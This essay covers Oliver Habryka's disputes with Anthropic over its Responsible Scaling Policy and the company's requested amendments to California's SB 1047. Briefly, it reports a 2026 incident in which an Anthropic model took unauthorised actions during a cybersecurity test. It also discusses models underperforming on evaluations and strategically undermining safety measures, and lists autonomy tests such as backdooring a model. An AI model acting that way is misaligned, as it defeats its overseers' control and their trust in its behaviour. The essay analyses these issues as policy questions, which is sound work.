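# Oliver Habryka on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its lobbying on SB 1047

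## Background: Habryka and Anthropic's first scaling policy

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that maintains it. Since September 2023 he has criticised the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. An RSP is a developer's published statement of the safeguards it will have in place as its models reach given levels of dangerous capability, and Anthropic's was the first. In 2024 the dispute spread to Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The dispute continued as Anthropic revised its commitments, publishing a third version in February 2026 and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that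 July.

Habryka's LessWrong profile (username habryka) lists Lightcone, LessWrong itself, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Lightcone also builds websites for other people's projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* credits it with the sites for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction from AI; and AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices.

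Anthropic's staff argue with Habryka on LessWrong largely because they already use the forum. By his account, a substantial part of the company's leadership reads or writes there. When the first RSP came out, an Anthropic employee posted it on LessWrong and took questions. A sharper exchange followed in July 2024 over non-disparagement agreements, in which employees promise not to criticise the company. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked people to sign such agreements and keep their existence secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default but had never tied them to vested equity (collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said everyone was now free to disclose having signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. Habryka wrote that calling them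 unclear was, as far as he could tell, a lie, because the secrecy clauses he knew of were perfectly clear. McCandlish then replied that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements. Habryka's profile still carries a notice that he has signed no contract whose existence he cannot mention.

Habryka has financial interests that bear on the dispute. Lightcone depends heavily on private donations, and at the end of 2025 he expected to close it if he could not raise about $1.4 million for the next year. He also thought that if Anthropic went public, its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who lent Lightcone the mortgage on Lighthaven, was an early investor in Anthropic. Both seem to give Habryka a reason to soften his criticism of the company. But he describes Lightcone's stance toward the AI labs as relatively adversarial,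 and some of his donors presumably give because of it.

### Where responsible scaling policies came from

The idea of a responsible scaling policy took shape at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. It became a separate non-profit and took the name METR on 4 December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), its general account of the idea, had come out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy.

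An RSP in this sense specifies how much AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up models until those measures improve. METR wanted every such policy to cover five things:

- Limits: which observations about a model's capabilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
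- Protections: which of the developer's current safeguards are necessary to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs in time.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer does what it promised, and what stops it from changing the policy hastily or out of sight.

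One example was a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a bioweapon. The developer would need to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. If it could not rule out this misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not rule out theft, it should guard the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. A promise to take a stated step if a stated condition appears is called an if-then commitment.

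METR also foresaw that careful developers might stop scaling while careless ones continued, and suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

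A month after publication, the group edited its page because readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable. The first version had presented RSPs as a pragmatic middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. It had also called adopting one a reliable signal that a developer *will* recognise danger and react. The group changed this to say that an RSP "should ideally" be a signal of how *likely* the developer is to do so, and added that voluntary commitments will not be enough.

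### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) put its policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and credited Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It centred on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level matched a degree of capability with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mostly security, in place before it trained or kept a model of that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone inside or outside the company used it.

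ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 in ASL-2, along with, probably, every other leading model of the time. An ASL-2 model may show early signs of dangerous knowledge, such as information about bioweapons that a search engine would not turn up, but it is too unreliable for that knowledge to be of practical use. For these models, Anthropic promised security against opportunistic attackers. It also promised to publish descriptions of its models, set rules for acceptable use, and train its models to refuse harmful requests, most of which it was already doing.

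A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs that it could replicate autonomously, meaning gather resources and keep itself running without human help. To test for autonomous replication, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines and hiding a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The threshold applied to a model's underlying ability, including any that could be brought out by further work costing under 1% of the original training, so training a model to refuse did not keep it below ASL-3.

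The safeguards for ASL-3 were much stricter. Security had to be good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense. Anthropic could release a model only after world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it and had failed. Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

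Version 1.0 left the levels at which a model itself might become an adversary almost entirely for later, and it did not define ASL-4. Anthropic promised to write a definition, with tests for ASL-4's warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and compared the method to building an aeroplane while flying it. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of danger in a whole field such as cyberattacks, or might survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. To handle one safely, a developer might need security against theft by state-level attackers. It might also need an "affirmative case" that the model would not strategically undermine its safety measures, though nobody in 2023 knew how to make such a case.

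Under its system of safety levels, Anthropic committed to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. During a pause, customers would keep access to the models they already had.

Anthropic's ability to stop in time depended on detecting danger early. It planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation a model would have needed without improvements in training technique). It also planned to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. It aimed to design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. For example, if the real danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 10. A model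 just below 10 at one test would be just below 40 at the next, still short of 60. This arithmetic holds if the tests really have a sixfold margin, but Anthropic acknowledged that designing such tests was a new and uncertain science.

### A model crosses the line early

Suppose Anthropic is halfway through training a new model. At the scheduled test, the model passes three of the five autonomy tasks, or 60%, which exceeds the 50% threshold. If the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue training. But they are unfinished, so it has to pause training and find out how dangerous the model is. Anthropic set out what should follow in each case.

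If the analysis shows that the test was too cautious and the model is not close to ASL-3 danger, Anthropic writes new tests, amends the policy through its formal procedure and resumes training. If the model is close, training stays paused until the ASL-3 security measures are in place. Anthropic would also have to finish its ASL-4 definition and tests before training further into ASL-3. If the model has already passed the real threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of security, decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them.

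A separate rule covered a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies, but in most cases did not expect to have to withdraw it. A LessWrong reader asked about this situation, in which businesses would already depend on the model. The Anthropic employee who had posted the policy thought it unlikely to arise because the company had set its thresholds conservatively.

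As written, this is a real pause with no expiry date. But much depends on the first judgement, whether the test was too cautious, and version 1.0 gave no outside body a say in it. Anthropic promised to report test results promptly to its directors and to publish them after a model's release "where possible". An outsider might see the policy change after a false alarm, but could easily miss a pause while it was happening.

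### How the policy could change

Anthropic could amend any part of the policy. The board of directors had to approve each change after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who would in time choose a majority of the board. The trustees' consent was not required. Anthropic also had to publish each change before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small, such as a new level or an adjusted test, but set no limit on how far an ordinary amendment could go.

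Under one clause, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

The breadth of these clauses became important later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He granted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made commitments it could not undo. Version 1.0 does give Anthropic a general power to revise the policy, but the warning about other developers is harder to find there. The emergency clause concerns a rogue state and imminent catastrophe,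 which is very different from a rival company with weaker rules, and a footnote rules out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for Anthropic's own.

### The case for such policies in 2023

Christiano made the fullest case for RSPs that autumn. ARC Evals credited him with much of the design, and he was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He nonetheless thought developers were unprepared for very powerful AI, and he believed that a global, enforced pause covering both AI models and computer hardware would reduce the risk more than any RSP. But he thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was also unsure whether a pause in the West alone would help, since hardware would keep improving and development might move to places with looser rules.

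Given that, Christiano argued, a company that states its conditions for stopping is better than one that vaguely promises to be careful later. He said that having to finish certain security work before the next model creates urgency inside the company, and that a published policy gives outsiders specific commitments to examine and to criticize if they are inadequate. He guessed that very good, well-implemented RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. He added that this could still leave a great deal of risk, and that people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" for a private company taking a 1% risk of causing human extinction.

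He approved of Anthropic's version, with reservations. He liked the concrete ASL-3 threshold and thought it was well over 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He found the tests rough, wanted outside audits of security, and thought that having the company's own board approve changes was a poor substitute for independent oversight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued more combatively in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas good RSPs were concrete and a necessary first step.

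Some of what the supporters hoped for happened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published policies of this kind by 2025. It is less clear how many of those policies would actually stop a developer, and Habryka doubted from the start that Anthropic's would.

Christiano thought voluntary policies were not enough, because some developers would never adopt them, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He supported them partly because he expected them to make laws easier to pass, by giving regulators tested practices to copy and by making strict precautions look normal. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they would make regulation harder. Within a year, both sides could see how Anthropic, the company with the first RSP, responded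 to SB 1047, a bill to make safety plans compulsory.

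## The 2023 objections to responsible scaling policies

Habryka set out his objections that autumn in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. Greenblatt argued the optimistic side, though he was not very enthusiastic about the policies. He agreed with most of Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), but he guessed that good policies might cut the risk fivefold, not tenfold as Christiano had said, and he doubted that they could bring it down to 1%.

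Habryka thought people were confusing Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the only real example he knew of, with an ideal policy that people at ARC Evals seemed to have in mind. He could imagine good policies of the ideal kind, but he thought Anthropic's did not "really have any teeth".

### The name and the definition

Habryka thought the phrase "responsible scaling policy" falsely implies that the speed of scaling mainly determines whether an AI company is responsible, that a company can scale responsibly at all, and that it should keep scaling by default. He quoted James Payor, who had written on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Payor liked much of the content but thought the name would make it harder to coordinate a halt.

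Greenblatt agreed that the name suggests false things, but did not think this mattered very much. Habryka thought it did, because he judges new concepts in AI regulation mainly by whether they describe the world correctly. He thought it mattered even on consequences alone, because he expected most people to take away only that these companies call themselves responsible.

He also objected to METR's definition of an RSP as specifying what a developer can handle safely. Habryka argued that no document can specify this, because it is a fact about the world. A developer can at most state what it *believes* it can handle, and that belief will presumably change a good deal over time, which makes it an odd thing to fix in a policy. He considered the definition too broad as well, because a well-known research paper on how models improve with scale addresses roughly the same questions, and nobody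 would call that paper an RSP.

Greenblatt answered by adding the word "claim", so that an RSP would state what the developer claims it can handle and outsiders could argue that the claim is wrong. This repairs the logic and fits what supporters wanted from a published policy, but it does not address Habryka's worry that a developer's beliefs will shift faster than a policy should.

### Predicting decisions or binding them

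Habryka saw a tension between a document that summarises, as accurately as possible, what a company expects to do in various circumstances and one that binds the company to do certain things. He thought people were treating RSPs as binding, so that a company could not announce a plan to hold back and later say it had changed its mind. He expected companies to respond by making no real commitments, and their policies would also fail to describe how their leaders actually saw the trade-offs.

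Greenblatt thought it was mostly good that an RSP makes it harder for a company to become less safe. He saw no problem with a single document that marked some sections as current policy and others as a tentative best guess. Anthropic's version 1.0 was written roughly this way, with firm rules for ASL-3 and guesses for ASL-4. But Anthropic's board could amend the firm rules too, so a reader still had to guess how hard it would be for the company to change them.

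Habryka proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Each company would state when it would stop scaling, or otherwise stop trying to develop AGI, and when it would resume. Outsiders could then criticise these conditions. He liked the parts of Anthropic's policy and METR's page that already had this form, and described a good RSP as a contract between AI companies and the public under which a company pauses when a certain capability appears, perhaps until a stated end condition is met. The new name would drop "responsible" and would not assume that scaling is the normal course. Habryka also thought the name took less of a stand on whether the document predicts a company's behaviour or binds it, though "commitment" sounds at least as binding as "policy".

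Greenblatt preferred the new term and thought it described what RSPs were meant to be. His one reservation was that it left out countermeasures, though he joked that adding the word would make the name terrible. When a company should pause depends on the protections it already has, so listing pause conditions makes little sense without also listing safeguards.

Habryka said he would much rather have frank interviews with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic, than an RSP. An interviewer would ask them why they are building AGI if they think it has a decent chance of killing everyone. More generally, he wanted people to be able to find out what AI company leaders believe about the risks, and when they think the benefits justify them. Greenblatt supported on-the-record interviews but also wanted a written, maintained policy, partly because employees could point to it when they objected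 internally or blew the whistle. Habryka agreed that companies should keep an up-to-date document of their scaling and safety plans, and by then the two disagreed only mildly about what companies should publish.

### The missing ASL-4

Habryka thought the most serious gap in Anthropic's policy was that it put off the most important decisions. Anthropic had only promised to define ASL-4, the level at which a model might act against its developers. Greenblatt called this an IOU on the most important questions. He thought the IOU was "probably ok-ish" and said he was not very worried about ASL-3 models.

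He also estimated the chance that Anthropic would honor the IOU. He gave about 60% to Anthropic publishing, within two years, ASL-4 tests and some ASL-4 safety measures that he thought sounded specific, if no model triggered ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the number. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a trader noted on *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3...*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The forecast as stated therefore lapsed about five months before it was due.

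Habryka was troubled by the other 40%, the case in which the crucial part never appeared. The RSP would still have led people to stop pressing Anthropic about building dangerous AI, and won the company the support of many leaders in AI safety. He said an earlier Anthropic announcement had left him with a similar impression. The Long-Term Benefit Trust looked like a check on the profit motive, but Anthropic disclosed, in one sentence deep in the announcement, that a supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trust. It had not said how large a supermajority.

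Greenblatt also worried that companies might never produce the policies they had promised, though he thought the risk was considerably higher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He proposed withholding full endorsement and continuing to press Anthropic until it had fleshed out ASL-4.

### Who will be left to object

Habryka doubted that withholding endorsement would work for long. He said most people in AI safety already worked for AI companies, and he expected the share to grow. He thought so many careers and reputations would soon depend on good relations with the companies that critics would have little support to withhold. Even if he kept refusing to endorse the policy, the endorsements that counted would increasingly come from people willing to give them. He also thought that if he did not object in 2023, the field would be in no position to object later, when it might become clear that the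 policy was not serious.

Greenblatt also found the trend scary and expected Habryka to lose influence over time. But he thought some influential people would still hold Anthropic to account, including the trustees, ARC Evals and some Anthropic employees who seemed to want a good RSP. He thought the trustees might have to approve changes to the policy, but they did not have to.

Both men liked the idea of safety staff at AI companies writing down in advance the conditions under which they would loudly quit, and perhaps sharing them with like-minded colleagues. Without this, staff might put off leaving indefinitely because they believed they could do more good by staying.

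### Tests that companies are paid to pass

The last objection applied to Habryka's own Conditional Pause Commitments as much as to RSPs. Any such scheme needs a test for when a company may proceed, but it is extremely hard to tell whether a system is safe or only behaving well because that serves some hidden aim. Habryka did not expect anyone to come up with a test that could withstand both billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure and AI systems much smarter than today's. The company would find a way to pass, and the commitment would then entitle it to scale.

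Greenblatt was more confident about detecting danger. He thought researchers could tell roughly when a given deployment of a model began to carry more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, though he was less sure about openly released models, which other people could keep improving. Habryka replied that such a test might work on a system picked at random, but that under an RSP the developer keeps adjusting its system until it passes.

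Greenblatt then narrowed his claim. He thought reasonably good tests could show that a model had *not* reached ASL-3 or ASL-4, even if the model tried to underperform. He did not claim that tests could show an ASL-4 model to be safe, and he conceded that his tests might fail if a developer worked hard to make a capable model look incapable. This was a large concession, because a company can use a test for dangerous capability to decide when to stop, but most of Habryka's argument was about what would let it start again. Habryka said he had no idea what a convincing safety argument for an ASL-4 model would look like. They ended with a brief disagreement over "control", Greenblatt's hope of using early powerful AI safely, even if it is hostile, by making sure it cannot do serious harm without getting caught.

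In a later note on the dialogue, Greenblatt wrote that he roughly stood by it but had become somewhat more cynical, perhaps partly because he had been arguing for the optimistic case. He wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause unilaterally, so voluntary RSPs can help mainly by building consensus or motivating work on countermeasures. He also no longer expected companies to commit in advance to specific tests that are hard to cheat, which brought him close to Habryka's position on testing. He thought companies could more realistically promise to let an outside reviewer see the relevant internal evidence and then publicly state the level of risk.

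### Could the security list force a pause?

Habryka had a sharper argument with Evan Hubinger in late October 2023, in the comments under "We're Not Ready", Holden Karnofsky's essay on pausing and scaling policies. It began when a commenter named Akash wrote that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that Akash had evidently not read the policy, and quoted its pause clause, its definition of ASL-3 and its ASL-3 safeguards. He did not think these were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but he called it patently false to say they were unclear.

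Habryka took Akash's side. He accepted that the deployment rules were real, but he thought little of the risk came from deploying models. He wanted to know what would stop Anthropic from training more powerful ones. He found only a list of security tasks for ASL-3, which Anthropic could carry out at any time, whatever its models turned out to do. The work would not be cheap, but he could see no real circumstance in which Anthropic would want to continue scaling and be unable to, which was what he meant by a pause. He compared the list to OpenAI's pledge to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which he said nobody would describe as a commitment to pause conditionally.

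Hubinger answered that the security conditions "could trigger a pause all on their own", because Anthropic had to meet them *before* it had an ASL-3 model. For example, if the security work finishes in June, a model that crosses the threshold in April has to stop training for two months, but one that crosses in July does not have to stop. Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could always end such a pause with enough time and effort, and that the commitment to pause was relatively weak. He thought this was reasonable because a model just over the ASL-3 threshold would not pose much risk if Anthropic did not deploy it. But ASL-3 had no upper limit until Anthropic defined ASL-4, so he agreed that a lot depended on that definition. Habryka concluded that "committed to a scaling pause" was barely true literally and that its implication was false.

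Hubinger was right on the narrow point that unfinished safeguards stop training under Anthropic's policy. Another commenter had noticed that Anthropic promised to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, and wondered whether it could comply by delaying a release while still scaling internally. Hubinger said no, because training and deployment had separate conditions. He was right about this too, since elsewhere the policy commits Anthropic to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures".

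The text gives Habryka's reading more mixed support. The security appendix does list things a company can simply do. It calls for an inventory of all software used in development, sweeps of the premises for intrusions, a rule that no employee can take certain sensitive actions alone, decoy systems to detect attackers, and a permanent in-house team that tries to break in. Anthropic had already started on these measures. But the main text also requires that theft of the weights be unlikely, or costly if a state attempts it. A company could complete every task and still not meet that requirement, in which case the policy, read literally, would keep training stopped. In 2026 Habryka wrote that some of the ASL-3 security text had never been achievable, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that Anthropic could just finish the list and go ahead.

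Both the list and the result left much to Anthropic's judgement. The policy did not say who would decide that theft had become "unlikely", and the board could change the standard if it proved too hard. Anthropic could also meet the other main condition, defining ASL-4 and its tests, because the policy set no minimum quality for either. The policy warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, which no company can produce on schedule. Such a requirement could have stopped Anthropic in Habryka's sense, but in 2023 it would have been part of ASL-4, which had not yet been written.

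### The prediction market

Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would make Anthropic pause, though he did not know whether the company would announce a pause. He suggested a prediction market, and Habryka opened one on Manifold titled *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments... cause them to pause scaling for at least one month?* (2023). The market covers the commitments as they stood on 28 October 2023.

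Habryka and Hubinger will decide the answer together. If they disagree, Habryka will ask Buck Shlegeris, Nate Soares, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, in that order, until one of them agrees to settle it. At Hubinger's request, a "no" has to wait until Anthropic reaches ASL-4, because a security pause could come at any time during ASL-3. The question can close earlier if neither Habryka nor Hubinger expects the answer to change.

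One trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced its commitments. Habryka replied that the new commitments would count if they were roughly stricter across the board. If they changed in other ways, he would resolve the question as "no", because the original commitments would then not really have mattered. Another trader thought the criterion was too easy to meet, because Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make some token improvement and resume. That trader estimated the chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems at about 5%.

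In the autumn of 2023, the market put the chance of a pause of at least a month at 35%. The price fell to 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October, by which time Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance at about 0% in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April 2026. The prices alone are weak evidence, since the stakes are play money and few people traded. But the decline fits Habryka's prediction that Anthropic would find a way to continue.

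Anthropic did stop some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The pause followed two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which its models run. This pause would not count in the market, because the 2023 security commitments did not cause it. It partly supports Hubinger's side, since Anthropic stopped to finish security work that it was able to do. But Anthropic stopped because of the incidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold in its policy.

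## Anthropic's requested changes to SB 1047 and whether they weakened it

Anthropic's policy left the company to judge whether its own precautions were good enough. SB 1047 would have let the State of California make part of that judgement. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with three co-sponsors, which *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* lists as the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

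The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a plan for testing and safeguards, called a safety and security protocol. In the July version, the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The developer also had to specify in the protocol which tests and results would justify this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and when it would shut the model down.

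The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, even if nobody had been harmed. According to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin SB 1047 AI Innovation* (2024), a law firm's summary from July, a court could then order the developer to modify the model, shut it down completely, delete it or pay damages. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' certificates of compliance and advise the Attorney General, while the Labor Commissioner would help protect whistleblowers. Companies running large computing clusters would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

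### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) sent its requests to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, under the heading "support if amended", a formal position in the California Legislature. Anthropic did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if lawmakers made all the requested changes. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

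Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's safety core, under which developers of the largest models would have a protocol, tell the public honestly how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. But the company did not want the state to decide what a good protocol contained. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that regulators might be wrong about which measures prevent a catastrophe. It added that its senior staff, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying it to a first product launch had still "uncovered many ambiguities".

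In the same letter, Anthropic cited the policy as proof that such plans were a reasonable burden for large developers. Christiano had hoped that voluntary policies would help make the case for laws, and Anthropic was now using one to support a legal duty to have a plan. But Anthropic also cited the policy's shortcomings to argue that the state should not yet enforce a plan's quality.

Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of such enforcement. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a defect in its protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic compared this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's maker, who could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate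 such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

### What the Legislature changed

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the final text that both houses passed.

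| Provision | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Attorney General can sue over any violation and seek penalties, shutdown or deletion | Allow suits only over a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Large penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; injunctions without that condition |
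| Safety and security protocol | Must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Let the developer choose the contents and publish a redacted copy | Must satisfy a duty of "reasonable care"; developer publishes a redacted copy and shows the Attorney General the rest on request |
| Frontier Model Division | New office oversees developers | Abolish it | No Division; an existing agency takes its main duties, alongside a board of nine |
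| Whistleblowers | Protects reports of violations or unreasonable risk, including by contractors' staff | Protect only direct employees' reports about the protocol | Keeps the broad protection; contractors can use the developer's reporting channel |
| Computing clusters | Customer checks and uniform pricing | Remove both | Keeps customer checks, drops uniform pricing |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

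Anthropic got much of what it wanted on penalties. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from a developer only if its violation of the safety rules caused death, injury, or theft of or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the cap would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also award damages on top of the penalty.

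The state kept more power to act early than Anthropic had proposed. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction against a developer whose protocol fell short of reasonable care. Calvin said the bar is high, because California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, but that the state could get one when truly necessary. Under Anthropic's version, the state could have sued over a missing protocol but generally not over a poor one. This limit was probably the most important of Anthropic's requests that the Legislature did not fully grant.

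"Reasonable care" is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, a standard American courts already use in most negligence cases. Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similar models. Anthropic had asked for a similar clause, but only for use after a catastrophe. The comparison with competitors could help a careless developer if the whole industry was careless, although none of these factors was conclusive.

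The August text eliminated the Frontier Model Division but kept most of its functions. The Government Operations Agency would update the size threshold for models, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors, and the board would have to approve its regulations. In a few places the August text was stricter than the previous version. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, where previously they would only have sent them to the Division. The rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings would face penalties.

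Anthropic lost most clearly on whistleblowers. It had argued that the July wording was broad enough to encourage spurious reports that leaked trade secrets, and said it did not mean to limit existing protections in the Labor Code. Under the final text, a developer still could not prevent an employee from telling the Attorney General about a model the employee reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. Anthropic's smaller requests had mixed results. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury and the explicit mention of deleting models, but the text kept a catch-all category of other grave harms, which Anthropic had called vague.

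### Why liability after the fact may deter too little

A LessWrong commenter identified a gap in Anthropic's deterrence proposal. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and can raise that much money. If its model contributes to $1 billion of damage, the developer can pay for all of it, so it has a strong reason to avoid such an accident. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay for only one-eightieth before going bankrupt.

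This changes which precautions are worth buying for the developer. Say a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. It prevents $4 billion of expected damage but saves the developer only $50 million in expected payments, because the developer can lose at most $5 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. The commenter concluded that the state has to penalise the risk itself, as it does when a nuclear power plant breaks safety rules without causing an accident.

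The commenter conceded that liability might work if several $1 billion disasters came months or years before the $400 billion one, because developers would have paid for the early ones and become more careful. But if AI capabilities advanced quickly, the first catastrophe might already be too large for any developer to pay for.

Another commenter replied that compulsory insurance for a very large sum might fill the gap, because insurers would charge careless developers more before any accident happened. This would work only if insurers could tell which safety practices reduce the risk, and if disasters were small enough to leave the insurers solvent. The first condition looks hard to meet if Anthropic was right that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's letter did not ask for compulsory insurance. The injunctions in the final bill address part of the problem, since a court could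 stop a dangerous release however little money the developer had.

### Amodei's letter, passage and the veto

On 21 August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. He said a main benefit was that developers would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them. He warned that AI systems might develop dangerous cyber and biological capabilities in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

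Some readers thought this urgency was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's resistance to a state regulator. One argued that if powerful AI was two or three years away, the state had to start building a competent agency immediately, because that also takes years. Another thought the Division was worth having even if it had only a 20 to 40% chance of giving good guidance, since useless guidance would burden companies relatively little. A commenter defended Anthropic, suggesting that it might reasonably consider a California office too weak for the threat and want federal security agencies to handle it.

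The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, with FastDemocracy listing 48 votes in favour, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated reason, quoted in notes on Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection had little to do with the provisions Anthropic had asked lawmakers to change.

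### What Habryka and other critics said

It is hard to find much about this lobbying under Habryka's own name. None of his last EA Forum comments, collected in *All of Habryka [Deactivated]'s Comments + Replies*, mentions SB 1047.

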